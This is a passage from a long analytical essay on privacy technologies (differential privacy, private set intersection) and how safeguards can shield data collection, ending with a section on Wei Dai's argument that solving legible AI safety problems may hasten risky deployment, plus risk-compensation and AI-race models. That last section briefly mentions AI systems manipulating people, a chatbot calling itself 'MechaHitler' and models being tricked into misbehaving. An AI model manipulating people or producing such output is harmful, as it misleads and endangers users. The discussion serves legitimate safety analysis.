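The table supports his point about efficiency, because at epsilon 1 adding noise on the device makes the error about 30 times larger. Some companies have still accepted the larger error. Cummings and Sarathy describe a messaging app that used the local version to find out which animated images were popular. Users' devices added the noise, but the company decided how much noise to add and what data to collect, so users gained less control than the word "local" suggests.

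Mironov's reply deals only with whether the owner can be trusted. If the 2,000 residents had added noise on their own phones at epsilon 1, the insurer would still know the district's rate to within about two percentage points, which is easily enough to tell a rate of 20% from a city average of 10%.

His reply also doesn't address whether anyone should have the data in the first place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2025), which involves an unnamed insurance company, recommends using differential privacy to retain overall trends from personal data that the law requires a company to delete. A customer who asks for deletion because she dislikes what an insurer learns from its records would get only part of what she wanted, because the insurer would still have those trends.

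### How the guarantee can shield data collectors

Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, examine what happens when people complain about a system that met its mathematical guarantee. In their hypothetical case, a large hospital system studying a rare genetic disease has a health data company run the analysis with differential privacy. Patients consent after hearing that researchers can analyse their data without revealing their disease status. A few months after the system starts, a life insurer combines the published findings with consumer spending data, identifies people with the disease and raises their rates.

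The patients protest that they expected their disease status to stay private and would not have agreed if they had understood the risk. The data company replies that the system worked as intended, and that the insurer would have reached similar conclusions without the published findings. But differential privacy shows only that the findings would have been similar without any one patient's data, which leaves open whether the insurer would have known as much without the study.

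The patients regret taking part, but refusing alone would probably not have spared any one of them the higher rate. If most of them had refused, the study would have ended. Each patient decides individually whether to sign a consent form, and each would be right to think that their own record won't make a difference.

The four questions have these answers for the invented study:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Each patient could withhold their own record for any reason. Only a large group of them could have stopped the study.
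2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** It met the fear that taking part would expose them. It didn't meet the fear that the results would raise their premiums.
3. **Did the project go ahead because of the safeguard?** Probably in part, since the patients agreed after hearing about it and later said that they had misunderstood it.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** Seeman and Susser mention nobody. An insurance regulator might have been able to act against the pricing.

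The data company could use the guarantee to avoid scrutiny. Differential privacy measures the added risk from each new release, which draws attention away from whether the company should have collected the data at all. Seeman and Susser point out that the guarantee also doesn't cover findings the hospital published earlier without noise, even if the insurer relies on them.

The choice of epsilon tends to favour the people who want the data. A researcher can say exactly how much accuracy she needs, but a patient can hardly say how much harm would come from raising epsilon from 1 to 2. Organisations therefore often decide which uses matter and look for the smallest epsilon that allows them. In the hypothetical case, a later clinical trial fails to reproduce the findings, and the obvious remedy is to add less noise next time. Seeman and Susser would like patients to help set an upper limit on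 epsilon.

The label can also reassure people who don't know the system's epsilon. A system with an epsilon of 10 is differentially private, although one record can make a result up to 22,026 times as likely. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) found that people were more willing to share information when the leaks covered by differential privacy were less likely. But the usual descriptions of differential privacy set people's expectations haphazardly and could mislead them. NIST, the American standards agency, published guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations assess vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever be re-identified.

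Seeman and Susser write that these problems "do not follow automatically or necessarily" from using differential privacy. They call it a major advance over earlier methods and attribute the problems to how it leads people to frame privacy, which organisations can correct. Their main example is hypothetical, so it shows how differential privacy could act as a shield, but not how often it does. They also cite interviews in which people who had implemented differential privacy indicated that it did little to disrupt many organisations' daily work. This fits their suspicion that the method can leave business practices unchanged, but it doesn't show that any company used it to overcome an objection that would otherwise have stopped a project.

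Cummings and Sarathy, who develop and study the technology, share the concern. They warn that an organisation can use differential privacy to shut down worries about consent and control that don't translate into technical language. In their example, which is close to the invented hospital's, a company shares statistics about its users' health with insurers and is considering adding noise. They suggest that before deciding, the company should examine whether sharing such statistics with insurers is acceptable and whether it could harm individual users.

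The noise might weaken users who organise against a company. If enough people coordinate what they post or click, they can push a learning algorithm in the direction they want. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) suggests that firms may adopt privacy techniques partly to reduce this influence. The noise could also strengthen such campaigns, since people may be more willing to join if they believe it hides their part.

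### Privacy controls and fairness

Dwork herself warned against expecting too much from privacy. *It's Not Privacy, and it's Not Fair* (Dwork and Mulligan, 2013) discusses companies that sort people into groups to decide which advertisements or offers to show them. Critics complained of discrimination, but people kept proposing privacy and transparency as solutions. Computer scientists had designed advertising systems believing that tracking people was acceptable as long as the companies didn't know who those people were.

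Dwork and Mulligan argue that such controls affect fairness only indirectly at best. A company can disadvantage someone as easily with information it obtained with permission as with information it took without asking. Even if every patient in the invented district had agreed to the count, the higher premiums would be just as fair or unfair to their neighbours.

Privacy rules can even make unfairness harder to find. Suppose a regulator suspects that neighbourhood pricing raises prices mostly for one ethnic group. To check, it needs to know the ethnicity of the people who pay more, so a rule against collecting this information would block the investigation. Differential privacy is less of an obstacle, because a count of each ethnic group in a district of 2,000 is about as accurate as a count of people who are ill. The regulator can therefore use the same kind of table as the insurer.

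Dwork and Mulligan wanted people outside a company to have more influence over what counts as fair. They suggested, among other things, that policymakers or others decide which people a system must treat alike, and that testers then check this with sample cases. A tester could send the insurer applications from two households that differ only in address and compare the quotes. Somebody would still have to decide whether address is a fair reason to charge a household more.

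## What privacy technology has been used to permit

Seeman and Susser's rare-disease study is hypothetical, but Apple, the US Census Bureau and Facebook have used differential privacy on data about very large numbers of people. Their experience is a better test of whether adding noise to the data overcomes objections to a project, and of what happens afterwards. Companies have also used related tools that let two organisations compare or add up their data without showing it to each other.

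### Apple's counts of words and emojis

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some data using the local version of differential privacy, which adds noise on each device. It began with four kinds of data from people who opted in: new words they typed, emojis, links that open a particular page inside an app, and look-up hints in its Notes app. In 2017 it added data from its iCloud storage service, and then health data.

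Apple did not publish its epsilon. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by taking the Mac software apart, changing its settings and watching what it sent. Each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is normal in the research literature. But a device could send several items a day, and privacy losses add up:

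| Data | Epsilon per item | Items allowed per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| App links | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look-up hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

A Mac could use up only 6 a day because app links did not yet work on that version of macOS, while an iPhone running iOS 10.1.1 could use 14. At 16, one person's data could make a result almost nine million times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee. The allowance renewed every day, unused amounts carried over, and there was no lifetime limit. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that the permitted daily total had risen by at least 29 and that phones also reported which web domains people visited.

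These totals describe what somebody could learn by linking all of one person's items. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, devices send no identifier, and the company discards IP addresses and any connection between records as they arrive, so it can't tell whether an emoji and a web domain came from the same user. If that is right, the totals overstate what Apple can learn. But users then have to trust Apple to discard the connections, and the local version was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

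Some information had no noise added to it. Tang and colleagues point out that each record carried a label, such as the one for the Russian emoji keyboard, that revealed which feature a person used and in what language.

Apple has since applied the method to more personal material. To improve its AI features, Apple makes up emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics. Each device selects the made-up email closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails. Apple learns which made-up emails devices select most often, but not which one any particular device selected.

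The four questions have these answers:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Each user could decline to opt in, for any reason.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** It met the fear that Apple would see what a particular person had typed. Users who cared about the total privacy loss had no way of finding out what it was.
3. **Did the collection go ahead because of the safeguard?** Probably in part, since Apple announced the two together. There is no sign that users had refused an earlier version.
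4. **Who could still object to what remained?** Users could opt out again, but they had no say in the settings. Apple doubled the daily allowance for new words between two versions of macOS, and the researchers noticed only because they compared the files.

Apple learning that an emoji is popular seems to harm no one. If the other harms are this small, the safeguard was worth having, even though its guarantee was much weaker than it sounded.

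### Citizenship figures for every block

The Census Bureau publishes counts for areas as small as a city block, which states use to draw voting districts. From 1990 it protected people's privacy by swapping some households' records with those of households elsewhere. *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (danah boyd, 2019) describes how the Bureau found that this no longer worked. Using only the published tables from the 2010 census, its researchers rebuilt a record for every person, and 46% of the records were exactly right. They matched 45% of the records to names in commercial files, and 38% of those matches were correct when checked against the real census, so they had identified about 17% of the population.

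The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Early tests alarmed people who relied on the figures, and in June 2021 the Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data, far above the values that Dwork had mentioned. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

The Trump administration wanted the Census Bureau to publish the number of adult citizens in each block. It had tried to add a citizenship question to the census, but the Supreme Court blocked the question in 2019 because the government's stated reason for it seemed contrived. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to give the Bureau their citizenship records instead.

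John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, set out the plan that September in a presentation titled *Census Bureau Citizenship Data Research and Product Development* (Abowd 2019). The Bureau would combine records from other agencies to estimate the citizenship of every person in the census, pass the result through its new disclosure system, and publish figures for each block by the end of March 2021. This was official policy. On a later slide, which was not marked as official, Abowd specified that the system would use differential privacy and that the citizenship table would share the census's privacy budget. So the Bureau did intend to use noise to publish citizenship figures for small areas.

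The plan dealt with two objections. The first was that census law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers. The noise would hide individuals. The second was that a citizenship question would reduce responses. The Bureau's researchers had estimated a drop of 8 percentage points among households that might include a noncitizen. Using existing records made the question unnecessary.

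Neither measure dealt with what states might do with the figures. The Campaign Legal Center (2020), a voting rights group, pointed out that the president's order suggested states could use them to draw districts with equal numbers of eligible voters instead of equal numbers of residents. Suppose two cities each have 300,000 residents, but one has 210,000 eligible voters and the other 150,000. If the cities share six districts with equal numbers of residents, each city gets three. If the districts instead have equal numbers of eligible voters, 60,000 in each, the first city gets the equivalent of 3.5 districts and the second 2.5.

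Noise that hides one household's citizenship barely changes totals of this size. Supporters of the change think it would be fairer because every vote would carry the same weight. Opponents think children and noncitizens deserve representation too. Differential privacy can't settle this disagreement.

The Bureau never published the table. According to its *Post-2020 Census CVAP Special Tabulation*, the Bureau stopped work on 12 January 2021 following an executive order on the census. President Biden did not sign that order until 20 January, so it can't have been the original reason. In February the Census Bureau (2021) announced that the Justice Department considered the existing survey figures adequate for enforcing the Voting Rights Act and had not asked for more.

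1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** The Bureau had to refuse any table that would identify people. The courts had blocked the citizenship question, but not on that ground.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** The Bureau expected it to.
3. **Did the project go ahead because of the safeguard?** It got as far as a detailed plan. The Bureau might have planned it anyway with swapping, which it had used for earlier block figures.
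4. **Who could still object to what remained?** A new administration could drop the plan, and did.

This is the closest that differential privacy has come in a real case to removing a broader institutional check, but an election intervened. The privacy guarantee also did not cover work inside the Census Bureau, which had to assemble a file estimating the citizenship of everyone in the country. The Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election*, published in August 2026, describes a library of records that includes the census and files from the tax and immigration authorities.

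### The ban on noise

The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's new statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the Bureau to protect people mainly by *coarsening*, which means rounding figures or combining groups. The Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data.

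The department argues that noise damaged public confidence. Its spokesperson criticised "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" in a statement to NPR but did not respond when asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Accuracy was in real dispute before the 2020 figures came out, and Alabama sued to stop the method. The case was eventually dropped, and map makers across the country used the noisy data.

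Seven specialists, including Abowd, answered the department in a post led by Cynthia Dwork. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, shows with an invented county that coarsening can fail even when officials apply it in good faith. North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for a single company, only these totals, to which the numbers here are added for illustration:

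- all beer-related employees in North Bend: 28
- all beer-related employees in South Bend: 43
- employees of the two breweries: 51
- employees of the two publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: 32

The last two totals add up to 83, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's 43 leaves 40, so the North Bend brewery has 20 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction. With noise in each total, the same calculations would give only rough answers.

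The Bureau can avoid this by publishing less. In its simulation, only 10% of the figures in one set of employment statistics would remain under other methods (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). By September the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of its largest household survey (Quinterno, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, 2026). It plans to release trial figures for the 2030 census in mid-2027 for public comment. A new president could revoke the order before that census.

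Citizenship is also part of this dispute. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, founded a think tank called the Center for Renewing America. Dwork and her co-signatories quote its complaint that with differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asks about citizenship. In Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, Abowd says the real reason for the ban is the wish to exclude noncitizens from the count. That reason does not appear in the order. But Vought has proposed republishing the 2020 results with noncitizens excluded and without differential privacy, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The Bureau also included a citizenship question in its 2026 test.

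In 2019, adding noise to the data was going to make it lawful to publish citizenship figures for each census block. By 2025, some people who wanted more information about citizenship saw the noise as an obstacle because it hides the status of individuals. Both views are accurate, because hiding individuals' status is also what would have made the block figures lawful to publish.

The ban removes a narrow safeguard without restoring a broader check, so critics of privacy technology shouldn't welcome it. The order gives no one a way to object to how states or agencies use the figures. People lose useful statistics, some of their confidentiality, or both. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that the order has become an argument against collecting census data on race and ethnicity. Without that data, it would be harder to show that a voting map discriminates.

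### Facebook's data on shared links

Facebook held back data that many people outside the company wanted. In April 2018, soon after the scandal over how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook profiles, it promised to let academics study how links spread on the platform. Researchers hoped to learn how misinformation affects elections. Two professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One to run the programme with Facebook.

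Privacy concerns delayed Facebook's release of the data for almost two years. Facebook worried that researchers might be able to identify users, and it was already in trouble for letting data collected by an academic reach Cambridge Analytica. In August 2019, the foundations funding the research threatened to withdraw. Facebook released the data in February 2020, using differential privacy to protect it. The tables covered about 38 million links, each shared publicly around a hundred times or more, and showed roughly how many users in each country, age group and sex had viewed, clicked or shared each link.

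1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Facebook, on the ground that the data might expose its users.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** Yes, well enough for the company to release the tables.
3. **Did the project go ahead because of the safeguard?** Largely, yes. The delay was about privacy, and the noise was a main part of the solution.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** Researchers had to submit proposals for independent review and sign an agreement about how they would use the data.

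Of the three uses of differential privacy, Facebook's most clearly shows a safeguard allowing a blocked project to go ahead, and it is a good argument for safeguards. The refusal to share data had been preventing research that could hold Facebook to account. Facebook added noise to the tables but still reviewed what they would be used for, so a political consultancy could not simply download them and start targeting voters.

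The privacy guarantee did not ensure that the data was correct. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data omitted about half of its American users, because it had left out anyone whose political leanings the company had not estimated. A researcher in Italy had noticed that the figures disagreed with another Facebook report. The guarantee also did not restrict how Facebook used the original records.

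### Google and Mastercard

An advertiser wants to know whether people who saw its advertisement later bought something in a shop. Google has a list of who saw the advertisement and a card company has a list of who paid in the shop, but neither wants to give its list to the other.

*Private set intersection* finds the people two lists have in common without exposing the rest. A common version works like this:

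1. Google and the card company turn each person's email address into a large number x, using the same public formula.
2. Google raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, and the card company raises each of its numbers to a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to x.
3. They exchange the scrambled numbers, and each applies its own secret power to the other's.
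4. A person on both lists now has the same number on both, because (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. The companies can count the matches, and if they shuffle the lists first, neither can tell who the matches are.

For advertising, the card company also attaches each person's spending, encrypted in a way that lets the amounts be added together. Google adds up the encrypted amounts for the matches and sends the total back to the card company, which can decrypt it. The companies might learn that 300 of the 10,000 people who saw the advertisement spent a total of $24,000 in the shop, without learning what any one of them spent.

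In 2018 Bloomberg revealed that Google had made a deal with Mastercard to measure how online ads affected purchases in shops. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) uses the deal as its main example of a privacy tool helping companies gather more data. Google's spokesperson said a "double-blind encryption technology" kept each side from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Mastercard denied supplying any individual's transactions.

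Yew and colleagues argue that companies used to keep their data separate partly for security and partly because the data were too valuable to hand over. Private set intersection removes both reasons by letting a company profit from its data without giving them away. They add that most uses of this kind of computation so far have involved data that privacy law does not protect. The law therefore gave nobody else a reason to step in.

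Here the incidental protection came from a new source. Each company wanted to guard its own assets, and that kept cardholders' purchases separate from their browsing. No ethics board or regulator had refused to let the data be combined, and cardholders had no reason to expect the separation to last. They also had little chance to object to the deal, since neither company had announced it to them.

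It is less clear how much harm resulted. Yew and colleagues warn that the link can show what someone buys in person, when, and for how much, though a design that reveals only totals would not show this about any one person. The concern is stronger when companies use the same tool to match their records and train a model on both sets, because the model can then predict things about individuals. For example, a card company and a health insurer could learn which purchases are associated with illness and use that to make predictions about people on neither list. There is no public evidence that Google and Mastercard did anything like this.

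### The charge of privacy-washing

Critics call it *privacy-washing* when an organisation uses a privacy measure, often a sound one, to make a practice that people dislike for other reasons look acceptable. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on encrypted patient records to help staff practise conversations with patients. If the hospital then sells the model to an advertiser that wants to target people with drug adverts, the encryption has worked throughout, but the patients have lost control of information they gave the hospital for their care.

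Another example is a tool that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. Using it is better for privacy than uploading a passport. But once websites can check age cheaply and without seeming intrusive, more of them may demand proof of age, or of other facts, where they previously asked for nothing.

It is hard to prove that a privacy measure has removed a broader check. The evidence would have to show that people had another objection and that the measure led them or a regulator to drop it. A company's praise for its own encryption does not show this. Google's answer about double-blind encryption did not address the complaint that cardholders were never told, but it did not end the complaint either. Yew and colleagues also note that the head of Meta's private computation team cited tighter data rules as a reason for the company's interest in such tools. Meta may have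 wanted to escape the rules, or the rules may have been working.

Users seem to understand the problem without knowing the technical terms. Yew and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study of these tools who said, "If you're using my data, then there's no privacy".

### Why Apple dropped its photo scanning

Apple tried to use private set intersection for a purpose that almost everyone supports. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check each photograph against known images of child sexual abuse before uploading it to iCloud. The phone would calculate a digital fingerprint of the photograph and compare it with a list of fingerprints from child protection organisations. The cryptography would keep the list secret from the phone, and the results secret from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then look at the matching images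 and report the user if the images were illegal.

Apple would learn nothing about the content of people's photographs unless they had such images. Privacy researchers and more than 90 campaign groups opposed the plan anyway. They mainly objected that a government could require Apple to add other images to the list, such as protest posters, and the same system would find the people who had them. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because it would hide the new searches just as well.

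Balsa and Shvartzshnaider add that scanning changes the rules for police searches. Normally an officer has to persuade a judge that there is evidence against a particular person. On-device scanning searches everyone's phone without a warrant, and even the lack of a report reveals something about the phone's owner.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, campaigners and researchers, and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, the company accepted much of its critics' case, explaining that scanning private files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for other kinds of surveillance.

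Only Apple could stop the project, and the safeguard didn't save it because the critics kept their objection broader than what the cryptography could fix. As child safety groups pointed out, stopping the project meant that some abuse images the system would have found remain in people's accounts. But the case shows that a sophisticated privacy tool doesn't automatically end an argument, at least when opponents have the advantages of a famous company, a public plan and experts on their side, which Mastercard's customers did not.

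### How Google's Privacy Sandbox ended

In January 2020 Google promised to stop its Chrome browser from accepting *third-party cookies*, small files that let advertising companies follow people from one website to another. It planned to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. With one of these tools, the browser itself inferred a person's interests from the sites they visited and shared only a few broad topics, such as fitness or travel, with advertisers.

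Balsa and Shvartzshnaider accept that the Sandbox would have been "certainly more privacy preserving" than cookies, but object that companies would still have tracked people everywhere and shown them highly personalised and perhaps manipulative advertisements. The Sandbox changed who could see a person's browsing history but left targeted advertising in place.

Privacy campaigners made this argument from early on, but the most powerful objection came from Britain's competition regulator. In January 2021 it began investigating whether the plan would strengthen Google's hold on online advertising, since rivals would lose their cookies while Google kept its own data about its users. In 2022 Google gave the regulator legally binding commitments, including a promise not to remove the cookies until the competition concerns had been resolved. Advertisers and publishers also complained about the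 replacements. Google postponed the change several times, abandoned the plan to remove the cookies in July 2024, and retired most of the Sandbox tools in October 2025 because few companies had adopted them.

So the regulator had something close to a veto on competition grounds, and a privacy safeguard could not satisfy it. In this respect, the case supports having several bodies with different concerns. But the harm that campaigners cared about continued in a worse form, because Chrome still accepts the cookies. Targeted advertising was going ahead regardless, so losing the safeguard left people with both the advertising and the tracking that cookies allow.

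### The Boston wage study

Secure computation can also help people hold institutions to account. Since 2013 a project in Boston has measured how pay differs by sex and race across the city's employers. Employers did not want to show their payroll figures to an outsider, so researchers at Boston University built a system that adds up the figures without revealing them.

Suppose one employer pays its female managers $5,200,000 in total and another pays $3,900,000. Each picks a random number to hide its figure, sends the random number to one server and sends its figure minus the random number to another:

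| In thousands of dollars | Real figure | First server receives | Second server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 5,200 | 8,731 | −3,531 |
| Employer B | 3,900 | 1,246 | 2,654 |
| Total | 9,100 | 9,977 | −877 |

Neither server alone can work out either employer's figure, but the two servers' totals add up to 9,100, the combined pay. With a count of the managers, collected the same way, the researchers can calculate average pay and compare it with the men's.

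As at Facebook, confidentiality had prevented useful research, and the safeguard made it possible. Yew and colleagues contrast the study with commercial uses because the organisers announced beforehand which data they would use and exactly what they would calculate. Employers then chose whether to contribute figures for that purpose. A later study of working conditions across 54 museums followed the same principle. Anyone who thought the comparison misleading could object or decline to take part before it was made.

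The employers made the choice, though, not the workers whose wages made up the totals. Most workers probably gain from evidence of unequal pay, so this may not matter much in Boston. It would matter if employers used the same system to learn what their competitors paid and then held wages down. The arithmetic would be the same, and each company's payroll would stay just as secret.

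## The argument that solving visible AI problems speeds deployment

The people who decide when to deploy an advanced AI can hold it back only over dangers they understand, so their objections may be narrower than those of the critics of Apple's photo scanning. Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues from this premise that success in some AI safety research may do harm.

### Dai's argument

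Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while problems they understand look unsolved.
2. They will probably deploy it even if problems they don't understand remain unsolved.
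3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Some illegible problems could cause a catastrophe if they are still unsolved at deployment.

Work on highly legible problems may therefore do little to prevent catastrophe, or even make it more likely. Dai's examples include an AI that says it wants to make humanity extinct and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons.

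Suppose researchers need eight years to solve the last visible problem and ten to solve a hidden one, and leaders will deploy the AI as soon as they see no unsolved problems. They then deploy it two years before the hidden problem is solved. If a new team cuts the work on the visible problem to six years, the gap grows to four. If the team instead convinces leaders that the hidden problem is real, the leaders wait the full ten years and the gap disappears, even though the team has solved nothing. This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it". For the same reason, further work on a problem leaders already understand can be harmful if other problems are still hidden.

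Dai left examples of illegible problems out of his post because he expected readers to dismiss them as unreal. When many people asked anyway, he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of his own attempts over the years. It includes these worries:

- AI may give some people enormous power, for example over space colonies, and the power may corrupt their values.
- AI systems may manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it.
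- Advanced AI may make it so easy to coordinate large organisations that wealth and power become concentrated.
- People may rely on AI systems that are bad at philosophy and make catastrophic mistakes about what matters.

One commenter replied that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after a powerful AI exists, as long as people can still correct it. Dai answered that human morality can be frightening, so it matters who does the correcting. If the commenter is right, deploying early is less dangerous than Dai fears.

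### Whether leaders wait

Another reader called step 1 "the halt assumption" and doubted it. Everyone could see unsolved problems in 2025, yet the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. A third commenter expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

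Work on visible problems looks much better if leaders won't wait for those problems to be solved before deploying. Suppose rivals force deployment after six years, whatever remains unsolved. The hidden problem is still open then with or without the new team, but the team has solved the visible one without reducing the time available for the hidden one.

Research on AI races gives the doubters some support. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from its own model and an earlier one that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not stop the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. Neither observed the leaders of real companies.

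Those leaders have since become more willing to talk about slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. Their statements make the halt assumption more plausible than it was when Dai wrote, although supporting a general slowdown is much easier than holding back a finished product.

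Dai accepted that leaders might ignore some problems they understand. He offered to replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment", which makes step 1 true by definition but narrows the argument to fewer problems. He had written his post in response to news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic would hardly delay a model because its model spec, the document describing how the model should behave, was mediocre. If Carlsmith improved the document, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but behave better.

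A commenter on Dai's list claims that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems. Even if that is true, the restated argument counts against this work only when it solves problems that were delaying a release, and outsiders can rarely tell which problems those are.

Research on a visible problem also does not always make the problem look closer to being solved. One reader noted that if researchers keep trying and failing to stop people from tricking models into misbehaving, their results strengthen the case for caution.

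### Spending extra safety on extra risk

Something like Dai's effect can occur even if a developer has no strict rule about unsolved problems, because the developer may take more risks with a safer system. In *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, Guest and colleagues (2023) warned of a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to go ahead but still dangerous to others.

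The economist Philip Trammell worked out when this would happen with a single AI lab. In *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), outsiders first do an amount of safety work S, and then the lab chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C. The probability that humanity survives is e^(−C/S). If it does, the lab gets C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The lab therefore picks the C that maximises

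(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is below k. Once the lab deploys, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises. With k at 1, the results are:

| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
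| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

Without a limit on capability, additional safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because the lab uses it to deploy something more powerful. If there is a limit, the lab soon has nothing more to gain from taking risks, and extra safety work then protects people. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer.

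The alarming column depends on safety concerns holding the lab back a great deal. A commenter doubted that any lab was holding back this much, and Trammell agreed that labs showed little restraint of this kind in 2024, though he thought it could grow as AI came to offer enormous benefits and large risks. He took no position on how big the effect is for AI. In his model, the lab is better off by its own standards at every step down the table, since it chooses to trade some safety for a more capable AI. Other people lose from that trade if they value survival more than the lab does, or if the lab has misjudged the risk.

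Competition can produce the same result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can wait, deploy its most powerful version, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both consider a disaster worse than losing the race. The paper examines the least risky outcome that rational states could settle on.

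In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that, the state that is behind holds off, and above about 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk per attempt from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, but any further reduction lowers it. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, because such states would deploy the powerful version anyway.

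Fudenberg and Koh reach a more encouraging result with two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. When the threshold rises faster, the firms can sustain restraint under a wider range of conditions, because a firm can stay level with the threshold and still grow quickly. Powerful AI arrives sooner as a result, but without added danger. However, the model uses a single threshold for all dangers. If firms kept pace only with safety progress on the dangers they could see, faster progress would lead them to encounter the dangers they couldn't see sooner.

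A regulator could face the same difficulty. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a rule that caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and makes a lab slow down when it reaches the cap. In his scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all the lab's computing power. If the research were half as productive, it would take twice as long. More productive research shortens the delay but leaves the risk unchanged under the cap, provided the assessors can measure all of it. Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

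These models show that Dai's conclusion is possible and that it depends on restraint. None of them estimates how much restraint real developers show, and all treat safety as a single quantity, so they don't distinguish visible problems from hidden ones as he does.

### A general case against doing good?

One commenter distrusted the argument because it has the form "if we improve something, other people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". The commenter mentioned the standard reply, "good things are good", without fully endorsing it.

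Dai answered that many safety researchers already reason this way about research that makes AI more capable. The commenter thought that research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai replied that a capable AI does harm only if somebody also deploys it too soon or fails to secure it, and that people who build such systems could equally say that good things are good. He is right that the argument's form doesn't refute it, but the argument depends on how large the bad response is, which he doesn't estimate.

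Other philosophers have taken similar reasoning much further. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. They argue that if AI is certain to fail at some point, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes it more damaging, because AI will be more powerful by then.

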